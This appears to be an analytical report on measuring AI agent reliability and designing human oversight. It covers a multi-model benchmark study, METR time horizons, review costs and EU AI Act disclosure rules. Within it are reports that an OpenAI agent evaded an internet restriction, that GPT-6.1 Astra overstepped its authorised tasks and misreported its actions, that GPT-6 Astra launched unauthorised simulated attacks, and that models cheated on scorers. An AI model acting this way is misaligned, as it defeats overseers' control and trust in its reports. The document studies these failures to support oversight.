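Ruling out rare violations also takes a great deal of testing. One of the two benchmarks in the study has 26 tasks, so running each five times gives 130 attempts. If none of them contained a severe violation, the 3/*n* rule would put the true rate below 2.3%, provided the attempts were independent. If repeated attempts at a task tend to have the same outcome, the limit is closer to 11%.

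### What 15 models showed

The researchers tested 15 models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require several steps, such as browsing the web and reading files. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the tests used only the remaining 26.

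Each agent attempted every task five times, with the model's randomness set to zero where users can control it. The researchers also gave the agents five rewordings of each task, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. In further tests, they injected faults into 20% of tool calls and changed the names and formats of data. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, a method researchers also use with chatbots. GPT-4o then searched the record of the agent's actions for violations.

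Overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of releases. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, although accuracy rose steadily on both. The first version of the study covered 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, according to Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security*. The researchers' own account in AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper* also described modest gains.

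Outcome consistency was low across all the models, so agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this may be because larger models have more ways to solve a problem. Another possible reason is that smaller models fail hard tasks every time, which also counts as consistency.

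Rewording the instructions reduced some models' accuracy considerably, especially on GAIA. An agent that misreads a GAIA question can run the wrong web search, while an airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from. Injected faults and changed data formats hardly affected most models.

The fault test may have been too mild to show a difference. In the published pseudocode, the program that injects faults retries each failed call up to three times before returning an error to the agent, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. Only about one fault in ten would remain after all three retries (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so agents would see an error in roughly 2% of their tool calls.

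Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's Claude models, but discrimination improved less evenly. On GAIA, newer models estimated their overall success rate better but did not get better at identifying the tasks they had failed, and a few recent ones got worse at it. On τ-bench, discrimination generally improved, but from a low level. For most models, selecting the airline tasks with the highest confidence was no better than selecting tasks at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. These estimates are imprecise, because an agent that solves 80% of 26 tasks fails on only about five. Still, they give a manager no basis for letting an airline agent decide which of its actions need checking.

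Newer models broke the rules much less often. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench. Most violations received low or moderate severity scores, but the scoring was lenient. The instructions given to GPT-4o described exposure of personal data as high severity, but most such cases counted as medium in the final metric.

### Objections and limits

Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent capable enough never to fail would need no separate measure of reliability, but they argue that current agents are far from that point. Measuring consistency separately matters most for agents of middling accuracy, because the formula for outcome consistency allows them a wide range of scores. At 60% accuracy, outcome consistency can lie anywhere between 0.04 and 1. At 95% it can lie between 0.81 and 1, and at 99% it is at least 0.96. Safety still matters at 99%, because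 the remaining 1% can consist of harmless errors or disasters.

Another objection is that more reliability is not always better. An agent that produces identical ideas every time is consistent but useless for brainstorming. The researchers reply that users can reweight or leave out any dimension that conflicts with their purpose. That is reasonable for a single organisation, but scores with different weights are not comparable.

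The study has other limits. It used two benchmarks, each with one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and runs its steps). A language model judged the violations and may have made mistakes. Setting randomness to zero may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in use. The newest model in the study came out in May 2026, before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The researchers also acknowledge that their score does not measure reliability in the classical engineering sense, which is the probability of working without failure for a given period under given conditions. Calculating that probability would require an agreed definition of failure and an operational profile, and neither exists for general-purpose agents. An overseer can use the reliability profile to see where to look for trouble, but learning how often the agent will fail at a particular company requires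 testing it on that company's tasks.

### Reliability and autonomy

Rabanser and colleagues propose that organisations should require more reliability from an agent the more autonomy they give it. A programmer who reviews suggested code can discard a bad suggestion, and the researchers credit this review for coding assistants being widely adopted despite their errors. When nobody reviews an agent's output, every error takes effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous agent.

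How much the requirement should rise depends on the reviewer:

errors that take effect = error rate × (1 − share of errors the reviewer catches)

If an agent errs on 10% of tasks and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, uncaught errors affect 2% of tasks. An agent working alone would need an error rate of 2% to do as well. But if the reviewer catches only 30% of the errors, uncaught errors affect 7% of tasks, and an organisation has little reason to accept a less reliable agent just because someone reviews its work.

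An agent's autonomy can also vary from one action to another. Pan and colleagues recommend writing an operating procedure for an agent, as one would for a junior employee. The procedure lists the tools the agent may use, the actions it must not take, when it must stop or ask for help, and which actions need human confirmation. They want these limits enforced by separate software that the agent cannot override.

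### From a profile to a supervision plan

A hypothetical airline has tested a customer-service agent on its own bookings. Having an employee check an action costs $2 and catches 80% of errors, so a check is worthwhile when the expected loss from the action is more than $2.50.

| Action | Error rate | Average loss per error | Expected loss per action | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report a flight's status | 0.5% | $40 | $0.20 | Runs alone |
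| Change a seat | 3% | $15 | $0.45 | Runs alone |
| Issue a refund | 6% | $150 | $9.00 | Needs approval |
| Cancel a booking | 2% | $400 | $8.00 | Needs approval |
| Delete a customer's records | Unknown | Very high | Unknown | Barred |

The agent makes more mistakes with seats than with cancellations, but a customer can easily change a seat back. Deletion is barred because an agent that passed 300 tests without a failure could still have an error rate of 1%, and it does not need to delete anything to serve customers. The airline should enforce the ban by denying the agent permission to delete in the database. A written instruction not to delete anything would be weaker, as the Replit case shows.

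The rest of the profile refines these rules. If the agent's refund decisions vary from run to run, two customers with the same ticket may receive different amounts. The airline can have ordinary software calculate the amount from the fare rules and let the agent only submit the request. If accuracy falls when customers write informally, the error rates in the table are too low unless the test messages resembled real ones. If costs vary widely, the agent needs a limit on the number of steps it takes before handing the customer to an employee.

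Predictability determines how much approval work the airline can avoid. If the agent's confidence separated correct refunds and cancellations from wrong ones, employees could check only the ones with low confidence. Most models did this poorly on τ-bench, so employees have to check them all. At 150 a day and three minutes each, the checks take seven and a half hours, which is nearly a full-time job.

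### What a human reviewer can catch

The plan assumes that this employee catches 80% of the errors. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, argue that organisations often rely on a human reviewer without making effective review possible. A reviewer needs to know what the agent can and cannot do, see enough of what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to step in before it does damage. In the systems they observed, developers concentrated on ways to step in, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, and did less to help users understand what the agent had done.

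Their clearest example comes from a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on its own kind of work. The task was to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent's answer was within the permitted margin, so a check of the result alone would have passed it. When the scientists reviewed the agent's method, they found it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, but on other data the same shortcut could have given a wrong answer.

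Reviewing an agent's process takes far longer than reviewing its result. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents answered a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words to produce an answer of two city names. Checking that answer by reading the messages would take about half an hour at 240 words a minute. Asking an agent for a summary is quicker, but the summary may be incomplete or wrong.

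A reviewer can also look for a few signs of error while the agent works. In the same laboratory, a scientist checked an analysis of walking flies by plotting the positions of the left and right legs, which should alternate. If they did not, something had already gone wrong. But the plot could look normal even when the agent had attached every label one video frame too early or too late. Quick checks like this catch the errors the reviewer has anticipated.

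Even a correct warning may not lead to quick action. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access. A monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. An overseer who relies on monitoring needs to know how long it takes both to detect a problem and to stop the agent.

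Passi and Singh also warn that people may become complacent when a system rarely fails, as already seen with driver assistance. They do not measure this effect, and their laboratory cases illustrate failures without showing how common they are.

The airline could test its reviewers, as suggested for police operators, by mixing deliberately wrong refunds into the approval queue, with a safeguard against paying them. If employees rejected only 20% of these instead of 80%, checking refunds would cost more than it saved. The airline could improve the checks by showing employees the fare and the refund rule directly from the booking system instead of the agent's summary.

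Passi and Singh place most of the responsibility on the companies that build and deploy agents. Builders should let users click on part of a result to see the steps that produced it. Deployers should give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop an agent, and should secure access to its logs before anything goes wrong, because otherwise the reviewer mainly serves to take the blame.

### Second agents and model updates

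Having another AI agent do the review would save staff time, but the two agents may make the same mistakes. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents were copies of one model, both failed in 90% of the cases where at least one did. At that rate, if each copy fails on 10% of tasks, both fail on about 9.5%, compared with 1% if their failures were independent.

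Using a different model for the second agent weakened the connection, but choosing one from a different company brought no further significant improvement. The experiment used mid-sized open models on retail and financial tasks, and the replacement models also differed in ability, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. The agents also passed work along rather than reviewing it. Even so, an airline should not assume a second copy of its agent will catch most of the first one's errors.

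Bhardwaj and colleagues also developed a certificate for groups of agents. It gives a lower limit, at a stated confidence level, on the chance that every agent in the group meets its requirements, without assuming that the agents' failures are independent. The limit depends on how much the testers measure. For one group of four agents, it rose from 25% to 41% when the researchers used more of the information in the same data about which agents succeeded together.

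Such a certificate applies only to the tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents that the testers used. Upgrading a model invalidates the certificate, and the researchers cannot say how quickly it loses value as conditions gradually change. They warn against software that silently carries a certificate over to a new model.

The airline's table has the same limitation. If the supplier replaces the model behind the agent, the error rate for seat changes may no longer be 3%, and the new agent may attempt actions that the old one never tried. The airline should keep the old version running while it repeats the tests or, if it cannot, send all actions for approval. It would need to test about 750 seat changes with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 6%. The ban on deletions needs no new estimate, because the database enforces it whatever the model does.

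### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

A newer model can be better at completing tasks but worse at staying within its limits. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to carry out complex tasks with less human help, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the release after internal tests.

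Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, describes two main problems with GPT-6.1 Astra. It tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user, and in some tests it failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

Unauthorised actions and inaccurate reports are worse in combination. A user can often undo an unauthorised action if the agent reports it, and an inaccurate report matters less if the agent has stayed within its limits. But a user who reads only the agent's report may never learn of an unauthorised action that the agent left out. Supervising such an agent safely would require permissions that block the action or logs that the agent does not write.

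OpenAI also said that one reason for the difficulty was the model's improvement on what the company calls laziness, or stopping before a task is complete. Jain told the Journal that it is hard to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. Rabanser and colleagues had found fewer violations in newer models, but this case shows that the trend can reverse from one version to the next. It also supports their argument for measuring safety separately, since a higher completion rate could have made this model look simply better.

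The public learned of the findings through the press, mainly from Jain's interview. News reports of the decision name the version, describe the kinds of failure and say that deceptive behaviour was more common than in the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. They do not give the number of tests, how often either failure occurred, how severe the consequences were or what standard the model had to meet. A company that already uses GPT-6 Astra therefore cannot tell from these reports how often it goes beyond its instructions or misreports its work.

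Outsiders could verify little of this. The UK government's AI Security Institute had tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra before its release. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Astra sometimes went ahead even after identifying an action as out of scope in its reasoning. The institute tested it without OpenAI's usual safeguards and noted that it may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

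These results make OpenAI's account more plausible because they independently show that a closely related model sometimes exceeded its authority. They cannot confirm that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse, or by how much. OpenAI's decision to give up a planned launch is also some evidence that it took the results seriously, though outsiders cannot judge whether its standard was strict enough or whether other considerations influenced the decision.

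OpenAI said it would investigate the cause of the decline and continue to refine the underlying model. Digital Trends and Mint reported no new release date. If OpenAI later releases a corrected version, customers will need to compare how often the old and new versions take unauthorised actions and give inaccurate reports on the same tasks before deciding which permissions to give the new one. The September 20 training incident involved a different model, but it led OpenAI to pause training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable systems until it had added safeguards.

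## Task length as a measure of what a model can be trusted with

The most widely quoted measurement of AI agents is much simpler than a reliability profile. METR, a research non-profit, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's headline figures use a success rate of 50%, so a model with a horizon of nearly five hours would fail about half the time on tasks of that length. A manager who hears only the five-hour figure may decide to leave the model alone with an afternoon's work.

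### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure. METR's later suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each attempt. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and times them on the tasks, usually over about four attempts at each. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the model makes six separate attempts at each task, without help.

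METR next fits a logistic curve, which falls in an S shape from near 100% success on very short tasks towards 0% on very long ones. If *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes, then

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂ *t*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher *a*, and *b* is the amount by which the log odds fall each time the task length doubles. METR finds the values of *a* and *b* that best fit the results, then calculates the task length at which *p* is 50% or 80%.

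### From 50% to 99%

Using its original suite, METR estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. These two figures determine the curve. The odds of success fall from 4 to 1 at 27 minutes to 1 to 1 at 289 minutes, a span of 3.42 doublings in task length, so *b* = ln 4 ÷ 3.42 ≈ 0.405. Each doubling therefore cuts the odds by about a third.

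| Success rate | Task length | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 27 min | METR's estimate |
| 90% | 7 min | Same curve, extrapolated |
| 95% | 2 min | Same curve, extrapolated |
| 99% | 7 seconds | Same curve, extrapolated |

The last three rows go beyond what METR measured and hold only if the curve keeps its shape. They still show that a manager can learn little from the 50% figure about which tasks can go unchecked. In the earlier check-or-accept example, checking was worthwhile when the chance of error exceeded 12.5%. On this curve, that means checking any task that would take a person more than about ten minutes. If an uncaught error cost ten times as much, the limit would be about ten seconds.

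The limits depend on which curve is used. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, considers a model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time. With Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, this gives horizons of 21 minutes at 95% success and 4 minutes at 99%. But it also gives 93 minutes at 80%, more than three times METR's estimate, so it probably overestimates the horizons at the higher success rates too.

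Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that, among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the time hardly predicts how difficult a task is for a model. Opus 4.5 may therefore fail about as often on three-minute tasks as on 25-minute ones, so a manager would gain little by assigning it only the shorter ones.

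METR does not publish a 99% horizon. It says this would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting a claim of 99% success at one task length would take about 300 independent tasks without a failure, more than the 228 METR has across all lengths.

Some tasks are much safer to delegate than others of the same length. METR looked at tasks close to GPT-5's 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across models. Repeated runs of one model on one task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the 60% expected if length alone determined the chance of success. But overseers cannot tell from a task's length whether the model will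 succeed on it every time or never.

### Wide intervals, few long tasks and cheating

METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval was this wide partly because there were too few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that only 14 tasks in the original suite took people between one and four hours, the range where the horizons of 2025's leading models fell.

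The estimates also change when METR changes its methods. When METR introduced its larger suite in January 2026, the horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Opus 4.5, but fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4. In March 2026, METR's correction of a statistical mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The human times are uncertain too. METR used an expert's value for the 29% of tasks that had no valid measurement. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the people METR timed were a small, biased sample. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%.

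By May 2026, models had reached the limit of what the suite could measure. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. A model cheats when it gets a passing score without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program.

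Counting cheating as failure gives the lowest time horizon. That figure is the most relevant to a manager, because work that only appears finished is useless. But a manager would also want to know how often the model cheats, which the time horizon alone does not show.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published on November 20. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. A longer time horizon on tasks that a program can score is therefore no reason to leave a model unsupervised on tasks that a program can't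 score.

### Whose hours the horizon counts

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete by how long they take a person. METR warns that it is not the length of time an agent can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a five-hour horizon is not a reason to check on an agent only every five hours. Between checks, the agent may have finished several five-hour tasks, or made a mistake in the first hour and built on it.

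METR's testers were also new to the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. Someone who knows the project may be much faster, up to ten times faster by one estimate. With a tenfold difference, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes would correspond to less than three minutes of an experienced employee's time. A manager who judges a task's length by how quickly the team normally does it could therefore give the agent much harder work than its horizon covers.

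Horizons do not carry over to other kinds of work either. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR found similar exponential trends in areas such as self-driving and computer use, but the horizons differed in absolute length. METR expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. In some areas, task length may not be a useful guide at all. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time was only weakly related to success on video-understanding tasks.

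### Code that passes tests but that maintainers reject

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic test of success, but at work someone also has to accept the result. In March 2026 METR published a study of how often software developers would accept AI-written code for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems from open-source projects. According to The Decoder, four developers who maintain three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes.

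The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests. To account for inconsistent reviewing, the researchers also had them judge human-written changes. daily.dev lists poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failure to perform the main function among the reasons for rejection.

If maintainers also rejected half of the passing work on METR's tasks, an agent that passed the tests on 80% of 27-minute tasks would produce acceptable work on only 40% of them. If they rejected half at every task length, at most 50% of the agent's work would be acceptable, so it could not reach 80% however short the tasks were.

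The rate may differ on METR's tasks or with current models. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, had no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments. METR therefore does not interpret the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. Automated tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI has found that some are too strict because the original developers wrote them to check one particular solution. But for a manager who wants to skip review, a test that passes bad work is the more serious problem.

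### Agents inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. Between January and July 2026, success rates generally rose across tasks of several lengths. But humans intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Suppose agents succeeded on 60 out of 100 such tasks, and people intervened in 32 of the 60. The other 28 succeeded without intervention. Some of the 32 might have too, since a person may step in to change the goal or save time rather than to prevent a failure. The success rate without supervision would therefore be between 28% and 60%. OpenAI says agents still require significant human steering, which suggests that many of the interventions mattered, but it did not measure what would have happened without them.

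The data have other weaknesses. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI's researchers also chose which tasks to delegate, so the operational profile reflects what they expected agents to handle.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam used later figures from OpenAI and similar ones from Google to estimate the length of task on which agents succeed 80% of the time. His estimate was about nine minutes for Google and, after adjusting upward for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, about 16 minutes for OpenAI. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was about four hours.

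Part of this gap may come from measuring task length by the time METR's testers take. If people who know the work are ten times as fast, four hours becomes 24 minutes, which is close to Naam's figure for OpenAI. But Naam argues that the newest models should have much longer horizons than Mythos Preview. Using an extrapolated horizon for those models, he finds gaps of 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google, which are too large for familiarity with the work alone to explain. The exact ratios are uncertain because they depend on that extrapolation and on an estimate of how long the companies' tasks would take a person.

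### A measure of progress

Many of these objections concern a use METR did not intend. Kwa and colleagues wanted to express AI capabilities in human terms and track them over time, and they found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) said from the outset that models could not reliably handle even relatively low-skill computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant.

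The 50% horizon is a sensible choice for tracking progress. METR needs fewer tasks to estimate it than to estimate the 99% horizon, and an occasional broken task distorts the estimate less. Errors in absolute length also matter less, because the doubling time is still correct if every horizon is ten times too long. ErnestScribbler's results support this: the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the horizons could change by a factor of 2.3.

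The defence works only if the error stays about the same as models improve. Naam believes the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. The maintainers' study found signs that the quality of AI-written code was improving more slowly than its test scores, though this was one of its weaker findings. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian add that equal multiples are not equal progress, since going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

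### What a manager would have to add

To decide which tasks can go unchecked, a manager needs to know how often the model does the organisation's own work to a standard its staff would accept. Suppose a software company will let an agent make small code changes without review if fewer than 2% of them are unacceptable. It selects 400 recent changes, each of which took its engineers less than 15 minutes, and has the agent redo them without help. The maintainers then review the results. If they reject three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.9%, and the company can go ahead. A fourth rejection would raise the bound to 2.3%, which is over the company's limit.

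The company should mix in some changes written by its engineers, without telling the maintainers which is which. If the maintainers reject 5% of the engineers' work, a limit of 2% holds the agent to a higher standard than the staff. The company should also record how severe each failure is and count any cheating as a failure, even if the tests pass.

At ten minutes per review, checking the agent's 400 changes takes about 67 hours, and the company would have to repeat the work for each new model. That may be worthwhile for small changes because there are many of them, but few companies have 400 comparable tasks that each take several hours. For these longer tasks, the company can still use a published horizon to avoid a pointless test. A model that fails half of all five-hour tasks under METR's clear instructions and automatic scoring is very unlikely to meet a 2% limit on similar tasks at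 work, so the company should plan to supervise those tasks from the start.

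## What the EU AI Act requires overseers to be told

METR publishes its time horizons voluntarily, but the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require companies that sell certain AI systems to tell their customers how accurate those systems are and what can make them fail. In the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. The Act's most detailed duties concern high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, scores credit or identifies people by their faces. The United States, by contrast, has just dropped its disclosure rule for predictive tools in hospital records.

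### Who must tell what to whom

*Article 13*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the provider to give the deployer instructions for use. These must state the accuracy that the provider measured and that the deployer can expect, the metrics used, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may change that accuracy. They must also describe foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider has to report performance for specific groups of people only "when appropriate", although an overall figure can hide large differences between groups, as it did with the British police database.

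Article 14 covers what the people who oversee the system must be able to understand and do. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
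- stop the system in a safe state

Article 14 does not specify what share of errors overseers must catch. It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, requiring two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities if they consider this requirement disproportionate.

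Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but sets no minimum figure. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* recommends that companies show compliance by documenting a system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and by recording how it performed in tests under difficult conditions. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the robustness and cybersecurity provisions.

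The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the regulator.

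| Who tells | Who is told | What |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Deployer | Accuracy, limits, risks and oversight measures |
| Deployer | Its own overseers | Whatever their training requires; Article 26 does not list the contents |
| Employer | Workers and their representatives | That the workers will be subject to a high-risk system |
| Deployer | People about whom it makes decisions, such as job applicants | That it uses a high-risk system |
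| Deployer | Provider and regulator | Risks and serious incidents |

The detailed information therefore goes to an organisation, and the recruiter who reviews applications may get only a summary of it in a training session. Article 26 does not require the employer to tell applicants how often the system is wrong.

### A statement for a recruitment system

Suppose a provider sells software that sorts applications for junior accounting jobs into "invite" and "do not invite". This is a high-risk use. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission's draft guidelines interpret the employment category broadly, so that it includes analysing and filtering applications in ways that may restrict access to jobs. Instructions that cover the items in Article 13 might read like this, with invented figures:

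| Required item | Entry in the instructions |
|---|---|
| Provider | Name, address and contact details |
| Intended purpose | Helps a recruiter choose whom to interview for junior accounting jobs; unsuitable for other jobs, promotion or dismissal |
| Accuracy and metrics | Tested on 4,000 applications to 12 employers, of which two experienced recruiters judged 800 suitable. The system recommended 680 of the 800 suitable applicants (85%) and 200 of the 3,200 unsuitable ones (6%) |
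| Circumstances that affect accuracy | It missed 35 of 100 suitable applicants with a career break of over a year, compared with 85 of the other 700. It has not been tested on scanned documents |
| Risks | May exclude suitable applicants and disadvantage women |
| Performance for groups | Missed 76 of 400 suitable women (19%) and 44 of 400 suitable men (11%) |
| Data | Typed CVs in English, French or German; trained on applications from 2019 to 2024 |
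| Interpreting the output | The score measures similarity to applications that recruiters judged suitable, not the chance of succeeding in the job |
| Planned changes | Retraining once a year, followed by the same tests |
| Oversight measures | A recruiter can reverse any recommendation, reads every rejected application that shows a career break, and can return all applications to manual review |
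| Resources and maintenance | Runs on the provider's servers; expected lifetime of five years; monthly updates |
| Logs | Each score, recommendation and final decision, with instructions for exporting them |

An employer could use this statement to decide which rejected applications its recruiters should review. In the provider's test, the system rejected 3,120 applicants, of whom 120, or one in 26, were suitable. Suppose 410 of the rejected applicants had a career break and 35 of those were suitable. A recruiter would then find a mistake in about one in 12 of these applications, compared with one in 32 of the rest. At three minutes per application, reading the 410 would take about 20 hours, while reading all 3,120 would take 156.

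But Article 13 does not expressly require much of what makes the statement useful. The provider could choose overall accuracy as its metric and report 92% (3,680 of 4,000 applicants), even though a program that rejected everyone would score 80%. Article 13 also does not explicitly require sample sizes or margins of error. The 35% miss rate for people with career breaks is based on 100 applicants, so the true rate could plausibly be between 26% and 45%.

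The statement also describes the provider's mix of applicants, 20% of whom were suitable. At an employer where only 5% are suitable, the same error rates would mean that 42% of recommended applicants are suitable, rather than 77%. Article 26 requires the employer to monitor the system in use and to ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It does not expressly require the employer to test the system on its own past applications before using it, although researchers recommend this kind of test for hospitals.

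Disclosing the gap between women and men would not make it lawful. The employer would still have to comply with equality law, and the figures in the instructions would show that it knew about the problem.

### Deadlines, standards and guidelines

None of these four articles applies yet. They were due to take effect for recruitment software and most other listed uses on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since July, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The amendment left the Act's core requirements unchanged, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. But it weakened a more general duty on providers and deployers, who must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI rather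 than ensure that staff understand it well enough.

A system already on the market by these dates is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, including copies sold later. If the recruitment provider sells its first copy in November 2027 and leaves the design unchanged, an employer could buy another copy in 2029 without receiving the instructions described above. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

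The European Parliament and Council gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, a European standard recognised for this purpose, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The standard EN 18229-1 is meant to turn the human oversight duties into engineering and management methods. In February 2026, VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) still described it as forthcoming.

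The Commission's guidelines were late too. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the first set was due on 2 February 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) came out in May and was open for public comment until 23 June. These guidelines are not binding and cover only which systems count as high-risk. They leave the requirements and the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* says the Commission had planned to develop those during 2026. The Omnibus added Article 26 to the provisions that the later guidelines must cover, but set no deadline for them. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has written its own guide to Article 14.

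### Whether informed people catch errors

Articles 14 and 26 assume that competent people who understand a system's limits and have the power to overrule it will correct many of its mistakes. An experiment with radiologists shows that competence and the power to disagree are not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

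| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

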